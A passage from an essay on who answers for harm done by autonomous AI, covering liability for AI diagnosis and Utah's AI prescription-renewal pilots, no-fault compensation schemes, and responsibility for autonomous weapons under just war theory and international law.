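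The electrician could also sue the developer under product law, but she would have to show that the system was defective. A test that misses 5 melanomas in 100 may be as safe as people are entitled to expect if the developer discloses that rate in the instructions. An American developer would have another defence, because makers of prescription drugs and devices can usually meet their duty to warn by warning the doctor instead of the patient.

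Now suppose that the dermatologist never met the electrician. She signed off 200 of the AI's reports in a five-hour shift, at 90 seconds each. Her name is on the report, but if the electrician asks what happened, the dermatologist can say only that nothing in the photograph caught her eye. Experiments on clinicians checking AI suggest that her colleagues would often have missed the error too, so it would be hard to prove her negligent. The hospital's managers owe a fuller explanation because they decided that 90 seconds was enough. An English hospital has its own duty to run a safe system of care, and the electrician could sue it for breaking that duty. To win, the electrician would need evidence of how many errors reviewers miss at that speed, and the hospital may never have collected any.

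Finally, suppose the AI decided alone, from a photograph taken in a booth at a pharmacy. The developer and the firm that runs the booth owe the electrician an explanation, but like the van's manufacturer, they may be unable to say why the system made this particular mistake.

A malpractice court would have no doctor to compare with other doctors. It might ask whether the service as a whole was reasonably safe, and the firm would have a strong defence, since the AI misses half as many melanomas as dermatologists do. Or it might ask whether a competent dermatologist would have caught this one. These tests can lead to different verdicts because software and doctors make different mistakes. Suppose that 2 of the dermatologists' 10 misses per 100 melanomas were careless, but that almost any dermatologist would have recognised 3 of the 5 melanomas the AI missed. If the court judges each case separately,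 the firm will have to compensate 3 patients and the dermatologists' employer only 2, even though the firm's service is safer.

Pathologists in the workshops held by Redrup Hill and colleagues had a similar worry. They distinguish a discrepancy, an ordinary difference of professional opinion, from an error, which falls below the expected standard. It is unclear whether courts will do the same for AI, or how many discrepancies would amount to an error.

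Product law matters more when no doctor is involved, because the developer can no longer defend itself by saying that it warned one. But the electrician would still have to prove a defect. In Britain, which has not adopted the new European directive, it is also unsettled whether software on its own counts as a product. If nobody was careless and the system was not defective, she will get no compensation under any of the three arrangements.

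### An eye test with no eye doctor

In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, an AI system that diagnoses retinal damage caused by diabetes without needing a clinician to interpret the images. People with diabetes need regular eye examinations because they may not notice this damage until it threatens their sight. IDx-DR examines photographs of the retina taken in an ordinary doctor's office, then either refers the patient to an eye specialist or tells them to come back in a year.

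The FDA relied on a study of 900 patients at 10 primary care sites. The system correctly identified 87.4% of patients with more than mild disease and 89.5% of those without it. If 100 in every 1,000 patients had more than mild disease, the system would miss about 13 of them and send about 95 others to a specialist unnecessarily.

Its maker, now called Digital Diagnostics, accepted liability for the system's diagnoses when doctors use it as directed, and took out malpractice insurance. The family doctor who owns the camera no longer has to answer in court for a diagnosis she was not qualified to make. The American Medical Association took a similar position in 2019, saying that developers of autonomous diagnostic systems are best placed to manage this liability and must accept it. Making the company liable is more useful than finding a volunteer who merely promises to take the blame, because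 the company knows the error rate, can improve the software and can afford the insurance.

However, by accepting liability, the company did not promise to pay every patient whose disease the system misses. It disclosed that the system would miss about one case in eight, so a patient may still have to show that something went wrong beyond the missed diagnosis. The task also suits autonomy unusually well because the software answers one narrow question, the disease usually develops slowly, and a patient whom it wrongly clears should have another test within a year.

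### Who is liable in Utah?

American law reserves prescribing for licensed professionals, but Utah can waive some of its rules for companies testing AI. Perrone (2026) reports in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that the state used this power to let a company called Doctronic renew prescriptions through a chatbot. Since January 2026, patients have been able to request renewals for about 190 medicines by answering some questions and paying $4.

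The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which both sides have signed despite its title, sets out how Doctronic's system renews prescriptions. The patient photographs the pill bottle or label, and the system checks a prescription database and asks about side effects, other medicines and recent tests. It may not start a new medicine, change a treatment plan or renew controlled drugs. Doctors must approve the first 250 patients' renewals before the pharmacy receives them, and review the next 1,000 patients' renewals afterwards. After that, they check 5–10% of renewals each month. According to Nonalgorithmic, the first two quotas apply separately to each group of medicines.

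The agreement makes Doctronic "fully responsible" for monitoring and operating the system, and injured patients keep any legal claim they have against the company. Doctronic must also cover the state offices' losses if its work leads to claims against them. Utah's licensing division promises not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber, as long as the doctor relied on the AI and had no direct contact with the patient. A prescription can therefore carry the name of a doctor who had nothing to do with it. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) complained that clinicians remain exposed to professional liability while AI companies try to avoid it. The agreement gives named prescribers some protection from discipline, but not from lawsuits.

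It does not require Doctronic to carry insurance. The company says it has a malpractice policy for the AI that holds the system to the same legal standards as a doctor, according to Fortune (2026). An insurance policy can pay damages, but courts decide which standard applies. Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford, says in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not settled whether the company is responsible in the way a signing doctor would be, mostly because no one has brought them the question.

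Patients may also find it hard to use the rights that the agreement preserves. Nonalgorithmic reports that Doctronic's terms of service say there is no doctor-patient relationship, cap damages and send disputes to individual arbitration. The state has also excused the company from the usual duty to keep patients' medical records and make them available. A patient who wanted an explanation could therefore lack a medical record, the first document a lawyer would ask for, although Doctronic has promised to log every decision the system makes.

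Utah seems to have learned from this. In October 2026, Nolla Health began using AI to issue first prescriptions for acne under Utah's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026). The state must see Nolla's terms of service before the service opens, and those terms cannot limit Nolla's liability for physical, medical or legal harm caused by what the AI produces. This appears to rule out a cap on damages, but it may still allow arbitration, since a company could argue that arbitration changes only where a claim is heard.

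Nolla's stages are similar to Doctronic's. According to ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), two doctors approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. In the second stage, which covers up to 500 patients, the AI prescribes directly and a doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. After that, doctors check a 10% sample each month, along with every case involving a side effect or a referral to a clinician. Before each new stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with doctors, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval.

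These stages also change who can answer a patient. While doctors approve each prescription, a patient can ask one of them why. Once they only check samples, there is a 90% chance that no doctor has looked at a given prescription unless something visibly went wrong. If the AI makes five mistakes in a month that cause no obvious side effects, such as treating another skin disease as acne, the sample has only a 41% chance of including any of them:

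1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41.

### What the pilots have found

Doctronic received 2,317 requests between January and September 2026, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them, according to company data that Nonalgorithmic cites. Reviewers flagged safety concerns in 13 renewals where both doctors disagreed with the AI. The company reports 97% agreement with doctors and no adverse events. The state has asked ten volunteer clinicians to review the results.

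Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor to review these recommendations agreed with 91% of them. In the other cases, the doctor asked for more information and a second doctor reviewed the request. The reported figure of 97% comes from counting a renewal as appropriate if either doctor accepted it. Counting either doctor's approval is a reasonable way to allow for differences between doctors, but it is more generous than relying on one doctor.

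A bigger problem is that the doctors judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI did not learn of an abnormal blood test, neither would the doctor, and the two would agree. Some medicines on the list, such as levothyroxine for the thyroid, are safe only with regular blood tests. The researchers in *JAMA Internal Medicine* say nothing public shows that the system has access to laboratory results or doctors' notes. Alan Smith, who chairs Utah's medical licensing board, says patients' circumstances have often changed when he sees them after six months.

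The absence of adverse events is also weak evidence. If nothing has gone wrong in *n* independent cases, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 3/*n*, using the usual 95% limit. For 600 renewals, that is

3/600 = 0.5%,

or one in 200. This would be alarming for blood thinners such as apixaban, which is on Doctronic's list. The true rate may well be far lower, but the pilot is too small to show it. And when the pilot was seven months old, doctors were still approving the renewals, as Fierce Healthcare reports. The results up to then show how safe the AI is with a doctor checking it, not how safe it will be alone.

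In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board objected to the pilot, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). They had learned of it only after it began and wanted the state to suspend it. The state kept it going but set up a working group with the board and involved board members in planning Nolla's pilot, as KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports. Other services have also started, including Legion Health's AI, which renews some psychiatric medicines. Doctors must agree with it on more than 98% of the first 250 renewals before it can proceed, according to PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients*.

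### What do patients lose by waiting?

Keeping a doctor in charge can also harm patients if there are too few doctors. In the workshops on Barrett's oesophagus, participants described an overstretched National Health Service, and one warned that people "need to seriously consider the risks if AI is not used". In Utah, all but five counties have a shortage of primary care doctors in at least some areas, according to Doctronic's proposal to the state.

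The best evidence of this downside comes from screening for diabetic eye disease. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf et al., 2024) reports a trial of 164 people aged 8 to 21 with diabetes. The researchers randomly assigned them either to an AI eye exam at their diabetes clinic or to a referral to an eye doctor. Within six months, everyone in the AI group had completed an eye exam, compared with 22% of those referred.

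That is a very large difference in completed tests, though it doesn't show how much sight was saved. Some of the difference came from putting a camera in the clinic. A specialist elsewhere could have read the photographs, so autonomy may have added only an immediate result. That is still useful, because the clinic can arrange further care before the patient leaves. A health system that requires a specialist to read every photograph also needs enough specialists to do so.

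The evidence for prescriptions is much weaker. Matt Pavelle, one of Doctronic's chief executives, told Fierce Healthcare that failure to take medicines as prescribed causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and that about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty in getting a prescription. By these figures, that difficulty would cause 37,500 deaths a year. But the 30% includes people who cannot afford their medicine, and a $4 renewal does not cover its price. Some of the others would have reached a doctor a few days later and come to no harm.

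About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that the state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. It had heard that patients liked being able to use the service at any hour and in several languages. To show that withholding autonomy leads to deaths, Utah would need to find out whether patients who use the service miss fewer doses or spend less time in hospital than similar patients who do not.

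AI renewals should be compared with the renewals patients get now, which are not always careful. According to Doctronic's proposal, clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. An AI that asks eight sets of questions may be more thorough than a tired doctor approving requests. But it is less thorough than Smith's appointment after six months, and patients who can renew in a minute may stop making that appointment.

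### Compensation without fault

The electrician might receive nothing even if everyone agreed that the AI's mistake had harmed her. Holm, Stanton and Bartlett (2021), in *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, argue that AI strengthens the case for compensating injured patients without asking who was at fault. Courts already struggle to separate each person's contribution to an injury when only people are involved, and they will find it harder to separate a clinician's contribution from an AI system's.

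New Zealand has had a no-fault scheme for accidents of all kinds since 1974. Since 2005, patients injured by treatment have not had to prove that anyone made a medical error. The scheme pays for care and up to 80% of lost earnings, and in return patients give up the right to sue for compensation. They can still complain to the Health and Disability Commissioner, who investigates what happened, and they do not have to accuse their doctor of negligence to get either the money or an explanation.

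But the scheme might not help the electrician. It excludes harm that comes wholly or substantially from the patient's underlying illness, so she would have to show that the delay, and not just the melanoma, had injured her. It covers failures to treat a patient, but New Zealand's courts have held that a "failure" means falling short of an expected standard. Claims over missed diagnoses, which are among the mistakes that medical AI is most likely to make, therefore still depend on something very like fault. If the expected standard is the accuracy that the developer advertised, a missed diagnosis within the advertised error rate may not count as a failure.

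The scheme also depends on a clinician being involved. It covers people who seek or receive treatment from a registered health professional, or receive it at a professional's direction. A patient whose doctor uses AI is therefore covered, but someone who uses an AI booth in a pharmacy with no doctor involved may not be. The Commissioner's rules also apply to organisations that provide health services, so New Zealand might require the firm behind the booth to explain itself but leave the patient without compensation, unless parliament extended the scheme to systems that it allows to act alone.

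Denmark's scheme suggests a better test for missed diagnoses. It compensates patients if an experienced specialist would have acted differently and avoided the injury, whether or not anyone was negligent. If a court or fund applied this test to the AI in the example, patients would be compensated for the 3 melanomas in every 100 that the AI missed but almost any dermatologist would have recognised. The AI service, though safer, would still pay for more of these obvious misses than dermatologists would under a negligence rule, so the same test should apply to both. Dermatologists would then pay for every miss that an experienced specialist would have avoided, careless or not, and the AI would no longer be at a disadvantage merely for being a machine.

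## What follows for weapons under just war theory?

Just war theory is about when killing in war is permissible. One part covers the decision to go to war, and another covers how to fight. Robert Sparrow's argument against autonomous weapons belongs to the second part. It is also the best-known defence of the dilemma's first step, that high-stakes action is permissible only if someone is responsible for the harm it may do.

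### The rules of fighting

Most of the rules on fighting appear in a 1977 treaty, the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The United States and Israel have not joined it, but they accept that many of its rules bind them as customary law.

If an army sends a drone to destroy enemy fuel lorries on a road that farmers also use, the rule of distinction allows it to aim at the lorries but not at a farmer's tractor. The rule of proportionality forbids the attack if the army expects the harm to civilians to be excessive compared with the military advantage it anticipates. The rule of precaution requires the army to do everything feasible to check what it is aiming at, to choose weapons and tactics that reduce the danger to civilians, and to call off the attack if the target turns out not to be military. The army also may not attack enemy soldiers who have clearly surrendered.

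Under these rules, a strike may be lawful even if the attackers foresee that it will kill the farmer, provided his death is not excessive. In that case nobody deserves blame for it, but the commander is still responsible in another sense, because the commander considered the danger to people like him and judged it acceptable.

The American philosopher Michael Walzer argues in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) that there can be no justice in war without "responsible men and women". He thinks that if there are war crimes, there must be criminals, and that we should be able to use a theory of just war to decide whom we can call to account and which of their excuses to accept.

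Walzer's claim could mean that armies must contain people who answer for how they fight or, more strongly, that someone must be responsible for each death. The weaker reading fits better with his interest in excuses, because there may be nobody to blame for a wrongful death if the soldier who caused it has a good excuse. An argument against autonomous weapons needs something closer to the stronger reading, since an army that uses them still has generals who can be tried for other things.

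### Sparrow's argument

In *Killer Robots* (2007), Sparrow defends the stronger reading. His argument runs as follows.

1. An army fights justly only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. If an autonomous weapon chooses to kill, the only candidates are its programmer, the commander who sent it and the weapon itself.
3. It is unfair to hold the programmer responsible.
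4. It is unfair to hold the commander responsible.
5. Nobody can hold the weapon responsible.
6. So it is wrong to use autonomous weapons in war.

Sparrow illustrates this with a case that Kneer and Christen later adapted for their survey, in which an autonomous aircraft bombs a column of surrendering soldiers. He stipulates that the aircraft acted for reasons, such as the burden of guarding prisoners or a wish to frighten other enemy soldiers, and did not malfunction or misidentify its targets.

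Sparrow accepts that programmers are responsible if they were negligent. But if they warned the army that the weapon might attack the wrong people, he thinks whoever decided to use it anyway is responsible instead. He also compares programmers to parents, who are not responsible for what their children do once the children have left home.

The case for holding the commander responsible is harder to dismiss. An officer who fires long-range artillery accepts the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place, and armies would like to treat autonomous weapons the same way. Sparrow replies that an autonomous weapon, unlike a shell, chooses its targets. The more the weapon's own choices explain the deaths, the less fair it is to hold the commander responsible for them.

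Sparrow thinks a weapon can be held responsible only if it can be punished, and that a machine that cannot suffer cannot be punished. He compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make choices their officers cannot fully control but are too young to be fully responsible for them. He thinks both fall somewhere between tools and fully responsible agents.

The comparison with child soldiers helps him less than it seems, because an officer who arms children is still to blame for what they do. Similarly, a commander is reckless if he sends a weapon into battle knowing that it is prone to massacre prisoners for reasons of its own. If nobody could have known this, he may have an excuse for the first massacre, but not for any later one.

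Sparrow's aircraft is also unlike the weapons that armies are likely to use soon. Those will probably be more like the bakery's van. If one bombs a surrendering column, the reason will probably be that its software misclassifies a white flag as tarpaulin. A commander can ask before the battle whether the weapon recognises surrender. If it does not, the commander makes a bad decision by using it against soldiers who may well surrender, whatever the weapon does next.

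The remaining cases resemble the hardest cases for civilian AI. The army tested the weapon thoroughly and used it only where it had worked, but the weapon still killed people it should have spared. In these cases, Sparrow's argument depends on whether his first premise is true.

### Unfair or impossible?

Tigard objects that Sparrow moves from saying it would be unfair to hold the programmer or the commander responsible to concluding that it is impossible. People can be held responsible unfairly, and often are. So Sparrow has shown at most that nobody can be held responsible without some unfairness, which an army might accept in order to use the weapon.

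Sparrow can reply that his first premise requires that someone can *justly* be held responsible. An army that punished a blameless commander for the massacre would not meet that requirement, and the punishment would be a further injustice.

Tigard's objection is stronger if responsibility means only that someone can justly be made to answer for the harm. It may be unfair to imprison the commander, but it is fair to make her explain to an inquiry why she chose this weapon, what she knew about its failures and why she sent it to that road. If Sparrow's premise requires only this, the commander often satisfies it. Sparrow would have to show that war demands more, and the farmer's death suggests that it does not always demand blame.

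In *Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems*, Smith (2022) proposes a different standard for when it is fair to hold someone responsible. Smith, who teaches at the US Naval Academy, thinks institutions should assign responsibility much as they assign taxes, under rules that people would accept if they did not know which position they would occupy. Someone who might turn out to be a defence minister, a contractor or a young lieutenant would not agree to rules under which only the lieutenant suffers for a weapon's mistakes. They also would not agree to let the lieutenant escape all consequences, since they might be the contractor who bears the consequences of the lieutenant's carelessness.

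Smith also divides the penalties among those involved. The company that designed the weapon might compensate the victims, while the commander loses a promotion and other people face criminal charges or public disapproval. In his example, a drone clearing a room ahead of soldiers shoots someone it wrongly classifies as a fighter. The commander could not have processed the drone's radar data in time to stop it, so it would be unreasonable to make the commander bear the whole penalty.

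Smith's scheme would probably make weapons safer, because it applies to people whom courts martial never try. He says some simulations used by defence consultants, which indirectly influence what armies buy, contain no civilians. An engineer who might be held accountable for civilian deaths would have a reason to include civilians. But a fair system of penalties does not make anyone blameworthy. Smith's scheme closes the responsibility gap only if Sparrow's premise is about what institutions may fairly require of people, not what they deserve.

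### Who bears the risk?

Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argue in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016) that responsibility is not the crucial issue. Engineers design things to a tolerance, meaning a level of failure that society accepts. If a bridge falls in a storm far worse than it was required to withstand, nobody may be to blame, and we do not conclude that building bridges is wrong. Simpson and Müller think the same can be true of a weapon. Its makers are responsible if they miss the standard, and the people who set the standard are responsible if it was too lax, but a failure within a proper standard may be nobody's fault.

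They think a weapon should be judged by whether it distributes risk fairly, and a weapon can reduce total deaths without doing so. Suppose an army could take a town with infantry, losing 10 soldiers and killing 5 civilians, or with autonomous weapons, losing no soldiers and killing 8 civilians. Using the weapons would cause 8 deaths instead of 15, but it would shift danger from soldiers to civilians. Walzer holds that soldiers must accept some extra risk to protect civilians, so he would have reason to object even though fewer people die. He would not have this objection if the weapons killed only 3 civilians.

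Simpson and Müller think that some autonomous weapons will pass such a test, and that governments therefore have a duty to regulate how they are designed and made. This is a better argument than Sparrow's for deciding which weapons to allow, but it is hard to apply in practice. A bridge engineer has decades of storm records, whereas an army has to estimate how a weapon will behave against an enemy trying to deceive it. The civilians who bear the risk also usually have no say in the tolerance another country's government sets.

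Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard (2022) argue that a responsibility gap can close if people accept moral responsibility for what an autonomous weapon does, even though they cannot predict it. The responsibility must be assigned fairly, and those who accept it must treat it as a judgment on their own character. A commander whose weapon bombed a column of surrendering soldiers, for example, would have to think of herself as someone who bombed them. Taddeo and Blanchard call accepting this responsibility a moral gambit, and they specify conditions under which people may take the gamble.

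The commander is gambling with her moral standing, whereas the blank check was mainly an offer to suffer punishment. If she takes the gamble seriously, she will want to know a lot about the weapon first. But she risks only her moral standing, while the weapon puts other people's lives at risk. It is also unclear why the judgment on her character would be true if she loses after taking every reasonable precaution. Like Williams's lorry driver, she was unlucky, and she may feel terrible without having shown herself to be cruel or careless.

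### Refusing a weapon that would spare civilians

In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, Filler points out that a commander who avoids autonomous weapons can still do wrong. He considers a commander who has a precise, tightly constrained but less proven AI system available and knowingly chooses a slower or less discriminating human process instead. He thinks this commander accepts avoidable harm "for the sake of moral safety". He applies the phrase "dirty hands" to this case, borrowing it from a debate, to which Walzer contributed, about leaders who do wrong to prevent something worse.

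The same point can be made in law, where the rule of precaution requires attackers to choose, among the means they can feasibly use, those that reduce harm to civilians. If an AI-guided weapon is better than the alternatives at distinguishing civilians from combatants, a commander who has one and doesn't use it may be breaking that rule.

Much depends on "less proven". Suppose that a rocket launcher in a village has to be destroyed, that shelling it would kill 6 civilians, and that an AI-guided weapon would kill only 2 if it worked as its makers expect. There is also a chance *p* that it would mistake a crowded shelter for the launcher and kill 30. The new weapon does less expected harm only if

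2(1 − *p*) + 30*p* < 6,

which means that *p* must be less than one in seven, or about 14%. If tests have put the chance at 1%, it is hard to defend the shelling. If nobody has tested the weapon near a village, the commander has no good way to tell which side of the line she is on, and her reluctance is not squeamishness.

Filler seems to agree, because he argues that armies cannot ethically or legally use a system in a setting where nobody can reliably understand it, and that a simpler weapon may be better than an inscrutable one. He notes that an algorithm trained in cities may treat ordinary behaviour in the countryside as hostile while working exactly as designed. So his warning about dirty hands applies to weapons that are new but well understood, and does not give armies a reason to rush untested ones into use.

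Filler denies that AI creates an unavoidable responsibility gap. He argues that whoever authorises force remains responsible, just as a ship's captain is responsible for a negligent collision that happens while she is asleep. But he adds that commanders are removed for failing to build organisations that act responsibly without constant supervision, not for every failure. The captain's case therefore shows why a navy might fairly take away her ship, but not that she is to blame for a collision that no training or procedure could have prevented.

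Sparrow could accept all the numbers in the village and still object. On his view, an army may not use a weapon that leaves nobody responsible for the people it kills, even if fewer people die. But the commander chose the AI-guided weapon after considering the village and comparing the dangers. If the weapon hits the shelter, the people inside, like the farmer, will have died because of a risk she knew about and judged acceptable. It is difficult to see why Sparrow's premise should count her as responsible for the farmer's death and not for theirs.

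### What war crimes law leaves out

Even if the commander is morally responsible, there is still a gap in criminal responsibility. Killing soldiers who have surrendered is a war crime under the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court. But the Court can try only human beings, and it can usually convict them only if they acted with intent and knowledge. A person intends a result if they mean to cause it or are aware that it will occur "in the ordinary course of events". The Court's judges have interpreted this awareness as requiring near certainty, so awareness of a risk is not enough.

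Take a commander who knows that a weapon attacks surrendering soldiers in 1 of every 100 missions. Before any single mission, she can truthfully say that she expected it to behave lawfully. If she sends it on 1,000 missions, however, the chance that it will do so at least once is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99996.

She is then practically certain that one of its missions will end in a massacre, but she does not know which. It is unclear whether a court would treat this as knowledge of the crime. Matthias raised a similar problem about error rates, but here whether someone goes to prison depends on the answer.

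Other courts have been less demanding. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that a person can wilfully attack civilians by being reckless about whether they are civilians. On that standard, the commander with the 1% weapon might be criminally liable after the first massacre, but a commander who was merely careless would not be.

Command responsibility covers carelessness, but only when someone else has committed a crime. General Yamashita, for example, was convicted over crimes his soldiers had committed. Under the Rome Statute, a military commander is guilty if forces under her effective control commit crimes that she knew or should have known about, and she failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. A weapon has no intent and cannot commit a crime, so its commander cannot be guilty of failing to prevent one.

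An officer could therefore be convicted for failing to supervise a brutal platoon but not for neglecting a fleet of drones in the same way, which gives her a bad reason to prefer drones. Parliaments could remove that incentive by making it an offence to deploy an autonomous weapon recklessly or without proper testing. Many armies can already punish an officer for neglecting her duties, though usually less severely than a court would punish a war crime.

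Deaths also go unpunished when humans choose the targets. On 29 August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after the people who ordered it mistook an aid worker for a bomber. A US Air Force investigation found errors, including confirmation bias, but no violation of the law of war, and the Pentagon disciplined nobody. Autonomous weapons would make unpunished deaths more common, but anyone who thinks such deaths make a weapon impermissible has to explain why the Kabul strike does not count against piloted drones.

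### When the state has to answer

A state can be responsible even if none of its soldiers is guilty. It must make reparation if its armed forces break the law of war, even if a machine chose the target. Sparrow's second premise omits the state as a candidate for responsibility. If Erskine is right that states can be moral agents, the state that fielded the weapon may justly be held responsible for the harm to the column.

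In practice, a farmer's widow gains little from this. Governments usually make reparation claims against each other, and hers may have lost the war or may not care. If she sues the foreign state in her own country's courts, it can generally plead immunity. Some governments pay bereaved families as a gesture of sympathy, without admitting that they owe anything.

The American law professor Rebecca Crootof argued in *War Torts* (2016) that autonomous weapons call for a new category of wrong. A tort is a wrong for which the law requires compensation, and her war torts are serious violations of the law of war for which a state would be liable whether or not any individual is guilty. She compares this to how industrial accidents led to modern accident law. In 2022 she extended the idea so that states would also pay for civilian harm caused by lawful attacks.

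The later version would help the widow more, because she would not have to prove that the attack was unlawful. Like strict liability for firms, it would also give a state a reason to attack less often as well as more carefully.

But a firm pays compensation because a court can seize its assets, and no court can easily do that to a powerful state. A government that thinks it must win a war may also treat compensation as a minor expense. War torts would give the family a recognised claim and perhaps a public finding about what happened. They would not send anyone to prison, and creating them would require a treaty among the states that expect to pay.

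### Approving a machine's targets

Many armies say they will avoid these problems by having AI propose targets and a person approve them. The most detailed public account of how this can work comes from Gaza. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to rate how likely people in Gaza were to be militants. Six Israeli intelligence officers described the system to him and said that at its peak it marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants.

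According to Abraham's sources, staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found that the system was right about 90% of the time. The army then let officers rely on it. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each person, mostly to confirm that the target was a man, and added nothing except a stamp of approval. The system sometimes marked police officers, relatives of militants or people who happened to share a militant's name. The sources also said that early in the war the army permitted strikes expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant.

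The Israeli army denied that it uses AI to identify militants. It described its systems as tools that help analysts, who must independently check that each target is lawful.

If the sources are right, up to 3,700 of the people marked were not militants. An officer spending 20 seconds on each name could approve the whole list in 206 hours. He would formally be in the loop for each decision, but he would lack the information and time to find the errors, and automation bias would make him less likely to look for them. In that respect, he is worse placed to answer for the harm than a commander who spends a week studying an autonomous weapon before releasing it over a stretch of road.

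The soldier who approved the killings may still deserve some blame, even if his superiors deserve more. He knew, or could easily have learned, that about one name in ten was wrong. The law of war requires attackers to do everything feasible to check a target and to treat a person as a civilian if in doubt, and it is hard to believe that he could not have spent more than 20 seconds on each name.

His superiors' decisions are also easy to identify. They accepted a 10% error rate after seeing the sample, allowed 20-second approvals, and set the number of civilians who could die for each target. They knew in general what the policy would do and could have changed it. So if the account is accurate, there were many wrongful deaths but not much of a responsibility gap. The people responsible can be found, but no institution is willing to hold them to account.

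Filler warns of this kind of case, calling AI a possible "moral car wash" because leaders can come to experience violence as technically authorised instead of as something they chose. He thinks that accepting a machine's recommendation without questioning it is no better than ordering fire based on an unverified report. He also argues that as weapons get faster, responsibility moves to the people who plan their use and set their limits. It seems better to look for responsibility among these planners than with the officer who gives approval, provided that the planners sign the limits and record their reasons.

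### The Geneva talks

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one can block an agreement. The group of experts that prepared for the convention's November 2026 review conference had a mandate to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty.

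Before the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). The Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer then circulated a slower timetable, with fifteen days of negotiations in each of the next two years and a draft treaty by 2028 (Løvold, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, 2026).

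Most states at the conference supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. Stop Killer Robots counted 98, Jurist reports. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day and argued that the existing law of war already covers autonomous weapons. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also resisted binding rules, according to two EU diplomats cited by Politico (relayed in Stanciuc, 2026, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*). France suggested a document with both binding and non-binding parts.

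Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text weakened overnight. At about two in the morning on Saturday 21 November, the draft still said "negotiate" and mentioned "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three both were gone. The states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Løvold is not neutral, since he works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, but his account of the wording is precise.

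The experts will work on this instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. The new mandate is a small step forward, since it covers the instrument itself and the earlier one covered only its elements. The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, defended the result as a significant step. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

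Russia's argument is partly right. The rules on distinction, proportionality and precaution apply to every weapon, and a commander who knowingly sends an indiscriminate one already breaks them. But a treaty could fill part of the gap in criminal law. If it banned weapons that cannot recognise surrender, for example, and states made breaking the ban a crime, prosecutors would not have to prove that a commander intended a massacre, only that she chose to use a banned weapon.

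Governments have therefore agreed neither to hold autonomous weapons back nor to change the norms of responsibility, the two ways out of Tigard's dilemma, and some are moving ahead with the weapons. Stanciuc notes that the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026. Activists told ABC News that drones able to strike on their own have already appeared in a few places in war zones, although nobody has yet deployed them widely.

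### Why medicine is different

Even if Sparrow were right about weapons, it would not follow that hospitals must do without autonomous AI. War is an exception to the ordinary ban on killing, and it covers soldiers only while they follow the rules of war. It is reasonable to say that nobody may use this permission to kill without taking responsibility for each use. That reason for requiring someone to be responsible does not apply when a hospital uses AI to examine a photograph of a mole, because the hospital is not relying on a permission to kill.

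Medical AI and autonomous weapons also differ in whom they put at risk. The AI that missed the electrician's melanoma was meant to help her, and she could have agreed to the test after learning how often it fails. The soldiers in the column were the weapon's targets, and the farmer on the road was in its way. None of them agreed to the risk or stood to gain from it. Sparrow objects that an army shows its enemies no respect if nobody accepts responsibility for killing them. That objection has no clear counterpart in a clinic trying to find a patient's cancer.

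Holding back AI also has different consequences in medicine and war. If a health system withdraws an AI that misses 5 melanomas in 100 and returns to dermatologists who miss 10, the same group of patients bears the loss. If an army gives up an autonomous weapon, its own soldiers may face more danger, and the people it would have attacked may be safer or, as Filler argues, in greater danger. Under just war theory, the army cannot simply add the deaths in these two groups together, whereas a patient choosing between two tests for herself has good reason to prefer the one that misses fewer melanomas.

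A hospital can also find out whether the system works by following its patients for years, and a regulator, a court or an insurer can demand the results. An army often cannot reach the place it has bombed, has reasons not to count the civilians it has killed, and investigates itself. Tolerating some errors is much easier to defend when outsiders can check how many there are than when only the attacker knows.

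The contrast is weaker when medical software selects people for harm, for example by ranking patients for the last ventilator, because the patients it ranks lowest may never have agreed to the ranking.

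## What can developers of AI agents do?

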